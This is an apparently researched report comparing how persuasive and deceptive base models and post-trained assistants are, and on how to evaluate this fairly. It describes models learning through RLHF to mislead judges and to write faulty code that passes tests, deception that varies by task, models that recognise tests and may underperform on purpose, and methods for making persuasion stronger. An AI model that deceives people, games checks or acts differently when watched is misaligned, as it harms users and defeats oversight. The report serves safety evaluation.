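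Yuan and colleagues started from assistants whose answers an automatic classifier could tell from human ones almost perfectly. After the researchers trained the assistants on human answers with equal weights, the classifier did much worse, and the answers came closer to people's in length and variety. Training on Reddit questions also helped on Stack Exchange questions, and vice versa. Telling the model to write like an ordinary user of the site helped less. The researchers conclude that post-training may mask a human-like capacity in powerful base models, and they warn that anyone who restores it could use it for impersonation and manipulation.

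This is the most direct evidence that someone holding only the released weights can recover human-like behavior. But it concerns the style and range of written answers from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a model can learn to write like a Reddit user without learning when a cheated buyer will walk away. A similar experiment on choices would train an assistant and its base model on the same human decisions, then check whether the assistant predicts them as well as the base model does. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) came close by training fourteen more models on Psych-101, but all fourteen started from base checkpoints.

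## Does predicting people better make a model more persuasive?

A base model may be a better starting point than the assistant for building a forecaster of human behavior. That makes the base model more dangerous only if its owner can use the forecasts to produce messages that change minds. People often have one of these skills without the other. A good pollster, for example, may write dull speeches.

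### From a forecast to a message

The argument for worrying about the base model is that it predicts people's choices better than its post-trained versions do, at least in long games. On this argument, a model that predicts choices well can also predict how a person will react to each of several messages, and whoever runs it can then send the one with the best predicted reaction. The most persuasive model anyone could build would therefore start from the base model.

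The step from choices to messages needs its own evidence, because a persuader has to forecast a difference:

effect of a message = average opinion after it − average opinion without it.

A model can forecast people's opinions well without being able to predict which message would change them more. Most people end a conversation with roughly the opinion they started with, so a model that predicted no change for anyone would be right about most people's final opinions, yet it would rate every message as equally ineffective. Even the persuasion game that Shapira and colleagues used didn't test whether a model could pick the message that would have sold more.

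*Artificial Influence* (2023) describes the obvious way to use such a forecast. The system produces many candidate replies and sends the one most likely to sway the audience, much as a politician might choose among drafts from a team of speechwriters. If the candidates' true effects follow a bell curve, the expected gain over a random pick is about

gain ≈ r × σ × e(k).

Here r is the correlation between predicted and true effects, σ is the standard deviation of the true effects, and e(k) is the average highest value among k draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.63 for 12 draws. Suppose σ is 3 points on a 100-point opinion scale and there are 12 candidates. The gain is then about 1.2 points if r is 0.24 and about 1.6 points if r is 0.33. Those were the correlations for the post-trained and base versions of Qwen2.5-32B, respectively, in the persuasion game, but nobody knows whether they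 would carry over to choosing messages. If all the candidates are equally persuasive, σ is zero and there is no gain, even with perfect predictions.

In other situations a forecast can help far more. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) builds on an economic theory called Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender influences a rational listener by choosing what to reveal. For example, an adviser might have 100 funds, 30 of them good, and a customer who knows how the adviser chooses which funds to recommend and buys a recommended fund only if it has at least a 50% chance of being good. An adviser who recommends only the good funds sells 30. One who also recommends 30 bad funds sells 60, because half of the recommended funds are good. But if the customer actually requires a 60% chance, she buys none of them. An adviser who predicted this would recommend only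 20 bad funds and sell 50.

The value of a better forecast depends on the situation, and only experiments can show how much it adds to persuasion in conversations with real people.

### Choosing replies with a forecaster

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this directly in their 2025 experiments. British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for a particular side, and rated the statements again. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict, partway through a conversation, how much the person's opinion would move. In later conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the system sent the one that the GPT-4o copy predicted would move the person's opinion most.

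For two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, this raised the average effect by 2.3 percentage points. The 8B model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the same two models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

The result is good evidence that someone can use predictions to persuade people. It is weaker evidence for starting from a base model, because the forecaster was a post-trained assistant that had learned from tens of thousands of recorded outcomes. The forecaster may also have learned simply to pick replies with more facts, which requires no insight into the reader. The replies it chose contained more factual claims, and in these experiments conversations with more claims were generally more persuasive.

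### Scale, training, instructions and personal details

The same experiments measured several other ways to make a model more persuasive.

| Change | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the pretraining compute, all models | 1.6 |
| Ten times the pretraining compute, open models with the same chat training | 1.8 |
| Ten times the pretraining compute, developers' own versions | 0.3 (could be chance) |
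| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Forecaster chooses replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Forecaster chooses replies, developers' own versions | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence instead of a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Personal details about the listener | 0.4 |

The rows on pretraining compute bear most directly on the choice of checkpoint. Developers post-train their models in different and mostly secret ways, so comparing finished assistants can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore took open models of different sizes from the Qwen1.5 and Llama 3 families and gave them all the same training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. The models with more pretraining were reliably more persuasive, so some of a model's persuasiveness comes from its base model.

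Among the developers' own versions, that relationship nearly disappeared. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), though outsiders believe both are much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute. They treat the two GPT-4o versions as differing only in post-training. That is likely, but OpenAI hasn't published what it changed. If they are right, testing the shared base model would have given one score for two products that differed greatly in persuasiveness.

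The results for the eight instructions the researchers tested also fit poorly with the theory that persuasion depends on understanding the listener. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques that rely on understanding the listener did worse than that basic instruction: deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the person's views, and moral reframing, which fits the argument to the person's values. This may be because the models used these techniques clumsily.

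Personal details didn't help much either. In some conditions the model or the forecaster received the person's age, education, party and explanation of their opinion, but the gain never exceeded one point. Binz and colleagues also found that such details helped little with prediction.

More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. The share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower in the March version of GPT-4o than in the August one. Telling Llama 3.1 405B to use invented information didn't make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods may have been a side effect of making so many claims.

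### Beating expert persuaders

In 2025 it was still unclear whether models could be more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with crowd workers, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All were finished assistants that the researchers steered with instructions, and the paper reports no extra training for persuasion.

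In nearly 19,000 conversations, the models beat every group. They moved opinions on British policy by about 14 points, compared with 8 for the debaters, who had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them helped only slightly, if at all. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser.

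The models' advantage seems to have come from writing faster and writing more. A debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 almost at once. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the models did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups and conditions in the two main experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness.

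If persuasion depends on volume, predicting people better helps little in a long text conversation. It might help more in a short message, such as a fraudulent text, where each word matters more. The experiments didn't test short messages. They also involved paid volunteers, and among those the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

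The study gives developers a reason to take released models seriously in persuasion tests. On ordinary political and charitable subjects, the models could beat professionals without anyone removing their refusals or retraining them.

### Does a model need to understand its listener?

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called MindGames, in which a persuader tries to get a listener to choose a particular one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things that the listener may like or dislike, such as the speed of AI development. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the listener doesn't know four of them. Revealing two particular effects will win the listener over, but revealing everything pushes the listener to a different proposal.

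The listener was a computer program that always chose the proposal that best fit its assigned values. It answered questions truthfully but gave no other information. When the persuader could see the program's information and values, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of games and people won 22%. When the persuader had to ask for them, people won 29%, while o1-preview did no better than chance. The model asked too few questions and revealed too much.

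Part of that failure came from poor elicitation. In small trials of 20 games each, o1-preview won 60% after seeing an example of a successful game, and 80% when the researchers made it choose explicitly between asking a question and revealing a fact. A test with only the standard instructions would have missed this ability.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested persuaders on a program and then on people. When the newer model o3 had to discover the listener's views, it won only 6% of games against the program. Against people with their own opinions, it won 43%, compared with 37% for human persuaders, a difference that could be due to chance. In its games against people, o3 asked fewer than one question per game and revealed about five facts. People apparently respond to relevant information even when it isn't tailored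 to what they know.

A model can therefore persuade people without working out what they think, but knowing what they think may still help. When o3 could see the listener's stated preferences, it won 94% of its games against people. If that figure is reliable, a model that could work out those preferences for itself would be considerably more persuasive, as someone worried about the base model would predict. However, the figure rests on only 18 games, and the difference between 43% and 94% was no longer statistically clear when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games.

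Neither study included a base model. The models they tested are also old, and newer ones may be much better at asking the right questions.

### What post-training can add

Post-training may also teach a model to persuade. The clearest early evidence is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a form of preference training.

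In one experiment, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Human judges had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. Training the model on a reward learned from the public's preferences between chatbots raised the judges' approval by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed how often the answers were correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, judges accepted 47% of its answers before training and 70% after.

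The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent but false arguments. In a parallel programming experiment, another model learned to write faulty code that passed the simple tests people usually try. Nobody had asked either model to mislead. Training rewarded answers that looked right, and these were easier to learn to produce than correct answers. The faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025 had a similar cause.

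The models were small, and the judges worked under time pressure. The "before" version had also been through some fine-tuning, so it wasn't a raw base model. The human judgments are still direct evidence that a later stage of training can make a model more convincing without making it more knowledgeable. A test of the earlier checkpoint would have underestimated how well the final one misled people.

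Developers can also train a model specifically to persuade. Cheng and You used reinforcement learning on a small assistant, Llama 3.2 3B, with another model as the listener. The listener rated its position on a seven-point scale, and the persuader was rewarded for moving that rating towards a target. Training raised the average shift over three rounds of argument from 0.21 to 0.38 points. The trained model also did better against two kinds of listener not used in training, so the improvement didn't just come from exploiting a quirk of one model.

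The gain is modest. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, moved the same listener by 1.27 points without this training. The listener models also varied widely in how easily they were persuaded, so it is hard to say what the shifts would mean for people. The model labeled "Base" in the results did not receive this training but had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment tests what the extra training adds to an assistant.

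A skill that seems to appear after post-training may partly be one the base model already had, made stronger. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. It identifies the attention heads (the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another) involved when the model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. Most of the important heads were the same in both versions. Post-training strengthened the heads that carry the user's opinion and left those that retrieve the answer almost unchanged. If this holds for other models, examining the base model could show that it has the mechanism for sycophancy, but not how strongly the finished assistant will use it.

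### Deception rises in some tasks and falls in others

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned Llama models in four kinds of conversation. Without being told to deceive, a model tried to persuade a buyer to attend a house viewing, give a patient nutrition advice, raise money for charity or bargain over a set of items. Another model played the listener. The researchers estimated how far the listener's beliefs were from the truth before and after the conversation and scored the change, so a higher score meant the listener had been misled more.

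| Task | 8B base | 8B instruction-tuned | 70B base | 70B instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House viewing | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Charity | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Bargaining | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Post-training made the models more misleading when selling a house and less misleading when giving nutrition advice or raising money. Abdulhai and colleagues write that it often increased deception in bargaining too, but in their scores, deception fell for the smaller model and did not change for the larger one.

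The large increase in the house task may come from greater competence at selling. The researchers suggest that the 70B base model scored low because it couldn't fully engage in the strategy of selling. If so, post-training made the model better at selling and more deceptive at the same time, and the base model's score is a poor guide to how deceptive a better-trained version would be.

Different post-training gave the opposite result. The researchers trained the 8B base model with reinforcement learning that penalized misleading the buyer. Its house score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the developer's own instruction-tuned version, though it also did somewhat worse at the task. The same base model can evidently become a fairly honest seller or a misleading one, depending on what its developer rewards.

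Results also vary widely between tasks when all the models are assistants. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models in 13,590 scenarios that included bargaining, debate, sales and committee decisions. A model's rank on one task barely predicted its rank on another, with an average rank correlation of 0.055 across ten pairs of tasks (1 would mean the same order every time, and 0 no relationship). The model that manipulated most in debate manipulated least in sales. With only six models, any single correlation is very uncertain, but the average gives no sign of a general tendency to manipulate.

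The causes also differed by task. The models misled buyers in sales mainly when the product had defects to hide, while in bargaining the penalty for lying mattered most. A developer who compared a base model with its released version on a single task could easily reach the wrong conclusion about which one manipulates more. Most of these scores also measure a model's propensity to manipulate rather than how well the manipulation works.

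### The base model as an upper bound

An attacker with unlimited money and data would lose nothing by starting from the base model. The more practical question is whether the base model would end up more persuasive than the finished assistant if an attacker gave both the same affordable amount of persuasion training.

The best evidence that predicting people better might make a model more persuasive comes from the experiments with the forecaster. Using it to choose among candidate replies added 2.3 points for open models with light chat training but only 0.6 for the developers' own versions. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that heavy post-training makes a model's replies more consistent, which leaves the forecaster less to choose from. This corresponds to a smaller σ in the formula for the gain. It also fits Murthy and colleagues' finding that models with preference training usually produce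 less varied simulated people. An attacker with a good forecaster might therefore gain more by starting from the base model or a lightly trained version of it. The results on pretraining also support this. Among models with the same chat training, those with more pretraining were more persuasive, which shows that some persuasive ability comes from the base model.

But a larger gain doesn't mean a higher final score. The small Llama model reached about 9 points with the forecaster, while the March 2025 version of GPT-4o reached nearly 12 without it. The two models differ greatly in size, so this isn't a fair test of post-training, but the most persuasive models in both of the large studies were finished assistants. The two versions of GPT-4o and the experiments by Wen and colleagues are also evidence against using a base model's own score as a ceiling, because later training appears to have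 raised persuasiveness well above that of an earlier version. Models have also persuaded people effectively while doing little to find out what those people think, so losing predictive skill in post-training may reduce their persuasiveness only slightly.

Present evidence suggests that the worst case is an assistant with further training for persuasion. The base model is also worth trying as a starting point, particularly for a system that chooses among many replies. None of these experiments gave a base model and its finished assistant the same persuasion training and then tested both on people, so starting from the base model could turn out to produce the more persuasive system.

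Records of which messages had worked would probably be valuable to an attacker, whichever checkpoint they chose. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the 2026 experiments against human experts, has withheld most of the transcripts. They often contain personal data, and someone could use transcripts labelled with their outcomes to train a more persuasive model.

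## Can a base or helpful-only model be tested fairly?

A fair comparison between a base model and an assistant needs a test that works for both, but most persuasion tests are conversations. An assistant has learned to answer one message and stop, whereas a base model only continues text, so after writing a salesman's line it may go on to write the customer's reply and the rest of the sale. A helpful-only model can hold a conversation without trouble, but testing either a base or a helpful-only model still requires someone to persuade. Simulated people may not react as real people do, and real people need protection from a model without safeguards.

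### Getting a base model to do the task

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) reports that base models given an instruction usually go wrong by repeating the question, making up more questions, adding background or giving a poor answer. Base models also did badly in the games study when the prompt was loosely worded. The standard prompt that Shapira and colleagues used ended with the beginning of a data record, the word "decision" and an opening quotation mark, so the natural continuation was the choice itself. Base models then put about 90% of their probability on the permitted answers, compared with less than 10% when the prompt had a looser ending. A persuasive message has no list of permitted answers, so an evaluator has no equally simple way to check that a base model is attempting the task.

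The easiest remedy, which leaves the weights unchanged, is to put a few example dialogues in the prompt and cut off the output where the persuader's turn ends. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) notes that base models follow plain task descriptions to some degree and often do better when examples are added. But the score then depends on the examples, and it's hard to know which to choose. Pu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting a Good Prompt or Providing Exemplary Dialogues?*, generated in-character conversations in Chinese and got the best results from randomly chosen examples and the worst from examples whose context was identical to the current conversation. That study wasn't specifically about base models, and nobody has run the same comparison for persuasion. Well-written sales dialogues could also supply tactics the model wouldn't otherwise have used. An evaluator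 can try several sets of examples and give the assistant the same ones, but a low score would still be ambiguous.

A second remedy is to give every model the same light chat training, as Hackenburg and colleagues did to isolate the effect of pretraining. But the effect of the chat training itself is uncertain, and even a little may change how a model predicts people. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) trained base models on the user's side of chat logs, and the models learned to write like users, who are often vague and leave things out. The same checkpoint can learn to write like a helpful assistant or like a careless user, depending on the chat data, so training on one dataset gives only one of many possible results.

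The third remedy is full fine-tuning for persuasion, which is closest to what an attacker would do. If the resulting model persuades nobody, the training data may have been poor, and if it persuades people very well, the data may have contributed more than the checkpoint. To separate the effect of the data from that of the checkpoint, the evaluator has to give the assistant the same training.

Training a base model to chat or persuade produces a new model. A developer can test that new model to learn what someone who stole the base model could build from it, but shouldn't report the result as the base model's own score.

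### Simulated people

Low-cost persuasion tests use post-trained assistants to play the target, such as GPT-4o in FAR.AI's test and another Claude model in Anthropic's. If post-training pushes a model towards behaving as people ought to, a simulated customer may calmly weigh the evidence where a real one would panic. Shapira and colleagues warn of this problem in simulations of voters and consumers. It would be a particular problem when testing a base model, because the model couldn't use its better knowledge of people's less sensible reactions on a simulated customer that doesn't have them.

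There is direct evidence that models are poor judges of what changes a person's mind. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and mark any reply that changes their view. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one successful and one unsuccessful reply. They asked eight models to play the original poster and judge each reply. The models were wrong 41–46% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas people preferred ones that brought in something new.

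The models also erred in different directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted a reply in 37.6% of its judgments and wrongly rejected one in 8.0%. For GLM-4.7, the figures were 13.4% and 30.9%. The same persuader would therefore look much stronger against Gemini than against GLM. Some of this error is unavoidable, since another person would probably also struggle to guess which reply had changed a stranger's mind. The study tested no base models, so it can't show that post-training caused the errors.

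Simulated users may also know too much. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real chats in which an assistant had agreed or disagreed with something the user believed, and compared the user's next message with a simulated one. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of disagreements and 8.2% of agreements. A simulator built on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant agreed with a claim that another model had judged false, the simulated user objected 58% of the time, often by correcting the claim it was supposed to believe, while real users objected 12% of the time.

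A target like this would catch a persuader's falsehoods far more often than a real person does, so the test would understate how well lying works. Simulators built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 distinguished agreement from disagreement about as much as real users did, but they pushed back much too often overall. The exact rates are uncertain because models did all the labelling in the study, but the simulators differed enough to justify checking each one against real conversations before using it.

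A base model may be a better starting point than an assistant model for building a simulated person. Naous and colleagues measured how well models predicted real users' messages, using perplexity, where lower is better. On conversations from a separate dataset, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model scored 40.9 and the ordinary assistant version scored 36.3, so the base model was no better without further training. The user model they trained from that base model scored 7.4. When they gave the base and assistant models the same training on users' messages, the one that started as a base model did better.

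The choice of simulator can change a result a lot. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of coding and mathematics problems when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when the trained user model did. But the trained model learned from people asking for help, so it may be no better than GPT-4o at imitating someone resisting a sales pitch.

The problem extends to training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse with a simulator trained to act as a user, while the assistant trained with that simulator still performed well with the role-playing models. A persuader trained on role-playing assistants could also do much worse with real people.

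Simulations may still be good enough for some purposes. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) notes, in its review of earlier work, that they sometimes predict the direction of an effect correctly but not its strength. That might be enough for an evaluator who only wants to know which of two checkpoints is more persuasive, provided the simulated people's biases don't favor one of them.

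### Targets that follow an equation

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, try to make simulated people err in more human ways. They give the model an equation for how a person revises a belief. For a yes-or-no question, one of these equations, Grether's model, amounts to

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β.

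When α and β both equal 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard account of rational updating. A β above 1 describes someone who overreacts to evidence, and a β below 1 describes someone who underreacts. Suppose a customer thinks a fund is equally likely to be good or bad (odds of 1), and then hears something that is four times as likely to be true of a good fund as of a bad one. Under Bayes' rule, the odds become 4 and her belief that the fund is good rises to 80%. With β = 2, the odds become 16 and her belief rises to 94%. With β = 0.5, the odds become 2 and her belief rises to only 67%.

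The researchers tested the method on trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, with a model playing the court. Large models mostly followed the equations, while small models did so less consistently. When DeepSeek-V3.1 received the strongest evidence first, it voted to convict after one round in 55.5% of cases under Bayes' rule, 88.0% when told to overreact and 6.8% when told to stay close to its starting belief.

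A model that follows an equation doesn't necessarily behave like a person. Cheng and colleagues therefore fitted Grether's equation to real verdicts from 446 court sessions and tested it on ten of those sessions. The equation matched the verdicts more often than a written character description did for five of the seven models, by 4.7 to 9.1 percentage points, and slightly less often for the two Llama models. The researchers appear to have included the ten test sessions in the fitting, which would favor the equation, and historical verdicts are very different from modern sales.

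They then ran OpenAI's games with several kinds of target. They scored MakeMePay by the average amount the target gave away out of $100, and MakeMeSay by how often the target said the codeword. Six models played the persuader, GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5 Nano played the target, and each pairing played 100 games. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b did well against every kind of target. Claude Sonnet 4 posed little risk to rational targets, which followed Bayes' rule, so an evaluator who had used only those would have considered it nearly harmless. But it often succeeded against the other kinds, particularly targets that followed Grether's equation.

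Two of the published transcripts are reasons for caution about these scores. In a MakeMePay game, gpt-oss-120b cited a watchdog's report, a matching donor and a deadline. The supposedly rational target accepted all of it as credible and chose to give $20, then $30. In a MakeMeSay game, the target reasoned that it would gain by saying the codeword and tried to guess it. It was cooperating, so its "yes" is no evidence of manipulation. Each example is a single game, but an evaluator who looked only at the averages would miss such problems.

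The choice of target also matters in training. Cheng and colleagues trained small assistants to persuade the simulated court and tested them on targets fitted to the real verdicts. Llama 3.1 8B moved those targets' belief in guilt by 26 percentage points after training on rational targets alone, and by 44 after training on a mixture of target types. Mistral 7B did slightly worse with the mixture, at 39 points compared with 42. A worst-case study that trained a model against only one type of target could therefore greatly underestimate how persuasive the model can become.

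### How many people a comparison needs

Experiments with real people avoid these problems, but they need many participants to detect a small difference between two checkpoints. The standard formula for comparing two averages is

people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ².

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's beliefs after the conversation and δ is the difference the evaluator wants to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at 5% significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If beliefs on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 and the difference is 3 points, the formula gives

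2 × 7.84 × 625 / 9 ≈ 1,090,

or about 1,100 people per group and 2,200 in all. This assumes random assignment, groups of equal size with the same spread, and one conversation per person. Detecting a difference of 1.5 points would take four times as many. Adjusting for each person's belief before the conversation reduces the number. If the first and final ratings had a correlation of 0.6, for example, about 700 people per group would be enough.

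In one experiment by Costello and colleagues, people talked to a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI had fine-tuned to remove nearly all refusals. In another, people talked to the standard version. When the models argued for a conspiracy theory, belief rose by 13.6 points with the altered version and 11.9 with the standard one. The researchers estimated the difference at 1.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 3.9, so the two versions may be equally persuasive, or the altered one may raise belief by 3 points more.

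The groups being compared had only about 550 and 400 people, and the researchers recruited them separately, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Both versions tried to persuade in 97% of these conversations. Because the standard model almost never refused on this subject, the comparison can't show how removing refusals affects a model that usually refuses.

### Protecting participants

The same experiments show a fairly responsible way to expose people to a model without safeguards. The consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, and participants knew they were talking to an AI. Everyone who heard the case for a conspiracy then read a statement that the AI might have used false information, and had a second conversation in which the standard GPT-4o rebutted the false claims one by one. Among people who had talked to the altered model, belief in the conspiracy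 fell by 19.2 points during this correction and ended 5.8 points below where it had started.

Averages can hide much larger changes in individuals. One participant, who talked to the standard model, began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior. That confidence rose to 99% after the conversation and fell to 10% after the correction. Without the correction, the participant might have left the study convinced.

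Protecting participants this way limits what researchers can learn from an experiment, especially about serious harms. If they correct a false belief immediately, they can't find out how long it would have lasted. Costello and colleagues had people write mock social media posts because getting them to publish conspiracy theories would have been wrong. A correction can't undo a real payment or an act of violence, which is why Google DeepMind's experiment used imaginary savings.

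Helpful-only and base models add risks. A participant could ask a helpful-only model for dangerous instructions and get them. A base model is harder to predict and might produce abuse or a stranger's personal details. Researchers can filter out such replies or have someone watch the conversations, but then they are testing the model plus the safeguard. They can also have participants read messages that a reviewer has approved in advance. That is safer, but the model can no longer respond to what the person says, which may be much of what makes it persuasive. Excluding vulnerable people is also sensible, but then the study leaves out the people a fraudster would target.

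### When a model recognizes a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently from how it behaves with users. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a pattern in models' internal activity that distinguishes test questions from ordinary chats. In Olmo 3, the pattern was already present in the base models, became clearer after instruction tuning, and changed little after that. The models rarely mentioned a test in their answers, though in the 32-billion-parameter version the share of answers with any sign of it rose from 0.9% in the base model to 3.4% after instruction tuning and 6.1% in the final reasoning model.

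Part of the internal pattern may reflect style, since the test questions included school math problems and other standard benchmarks, which don't look much like everyday chats. The study also didn't measure persuasion. But if post-training makes a model better at recognizing tests, it could greatly affect a comparison of checkpoints. An assistant that recognizes a persuasion test might refuse or tone down its arguments, because it learned in training to do so when someone may be checking. A base model without refusal training wouldn't have learned this. The assistant would then look less manipulative, relative to the base model, than it is in ordinary use.

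A test can also make a model's behavior look worse than it would be in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly in a test because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. A model that recognizes a test could also deliberately score below its true ability, a risk that *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) raises for capability tests in general.

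How often this distorts results is unclear. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one group of researchers found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. But Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested that the results would be unreliable. A model may also recognize a test without saying so, since in Heidari and colleagues' experiments a model's answer to a question was a very poor guide to the internal pattern for that question.

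An evaluator can give every checkpoint two forms of each persuasion test, one that is obviously a test and one built from the wording of real conversations. If the assistant makes more harmful attempts in the realistic form and the base model doesn't, the assistant probably scored lower on the obvious form because it recognized the test.

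## What laboratories test and what the rules require

Each developer's test avoids some of these problems but has others. Google pays people to talk with a model that it has told to manipulate them. Anthropic has a helpful-only model run a covert campaign on simulated social media. xAI uses a word game between two models. OpenAI once tested persuasion with and without safeguards, but removed persuasion from its list of severe risks in April 2025. None of the four appears to have published a persuasion score for a base model. European rules require more than most of these tests provide, while the main American state laws barely address the subject.

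### Google's framework

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 14 pages on harmful manipulation. Most of them cover the model's assessment against Google's critical capability level, and shorter parts cover the threats Google considers, its elicitation and tests by outside groups. The report on Gemini 3 Pro, published eleven months earlier, had about three pages on the subject. The whole model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, was six pages long, and Fortune reported that an AI governance expert found its information on safety testing "meager".

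The Argon report also has a chapter on safeguards against misuse, which covers tests of which requests they cover and how well they withstand jailbreaks. The chapter has headings for tests on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological weapons, but none for manipulation. Google seems to put more effort into measuring whether a model can manipulate people than into measuring whether safeguards would stop a user who asked the model to do so. King notes that Google separately tests some related safeguards, such as those against terrorist content.

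Google added manipulation to its list of severe risks in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) describes the addition as a category for persuasiveness. The current rules are in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. A model reaches the critical level for manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, enough that severe additional harm can reasonably be expected. Google calls this level exploratory and expects to revise it. Version 3.1 also adds a lower level for significant but less than severe risks in weapons and AI research, but it has no such level for manipulation.

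Google assesses "various checkpoints or versions" of a model, before and after release. That wording would allow tests of a base model, but the detailed procedure focuses on later stages. Google fully assesses a new model before its first public release. After each later round of post-training, it checks whether the model's abilities have changed materially, based on the model's size, origins and general benchmark scores. It repeats the full assessment only if the model has gained meaningful abilities that could undermine the original case for releasing it.

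This procedure saves a lot of work, but it could miss a change in persuasiveness. Post-training alone probably made the March 2025 version of GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 one, and Claude Mythos 5 was worse at running influence campaigns than Opus 4.8, a less capable model overall. General benchmarks may therefore be a poor way to decide when to test for manipulation. Google may also run a light version of its manipulation tests at this point, though the framework doesn't require it.

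Google DeepMind followed this procedure with Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports that the model had no meaningful new abilities in the areas the framework covers, so the company relied on its assessment of Gemini 3.7 Flash. However, the new model's rate of safety violations in languages other than English was 5.4 percentage points higher on an automated test, although reviewers found that most of the flagged replies were false alarms or not serious. That result isn't about persuasion, but it is a reminder that two versions with similar abilities can respond to users differently.

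### Why Google asks for only moderate security

Google recommends that any developer whose model reaches the manipulation level protect its weights at "Security Level 2+". This level adds defenses against insiders and well-funded non-state groups to the second level of a scale by the research institute RAND. The added defenses include background checks, simulated attacks and a 24-hour response team.

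Google does not recommend more security because the harm would build up slowly and society has other defenses. A campaign to mislead voters takes time, during which journalists can expose it and platforms can close accounts. Google thinks these defenses make it hard to justify very strict security, which would slow down useful research. But manipulation can damage these defenses, since misled people may distrust the journalists who try to correct them.

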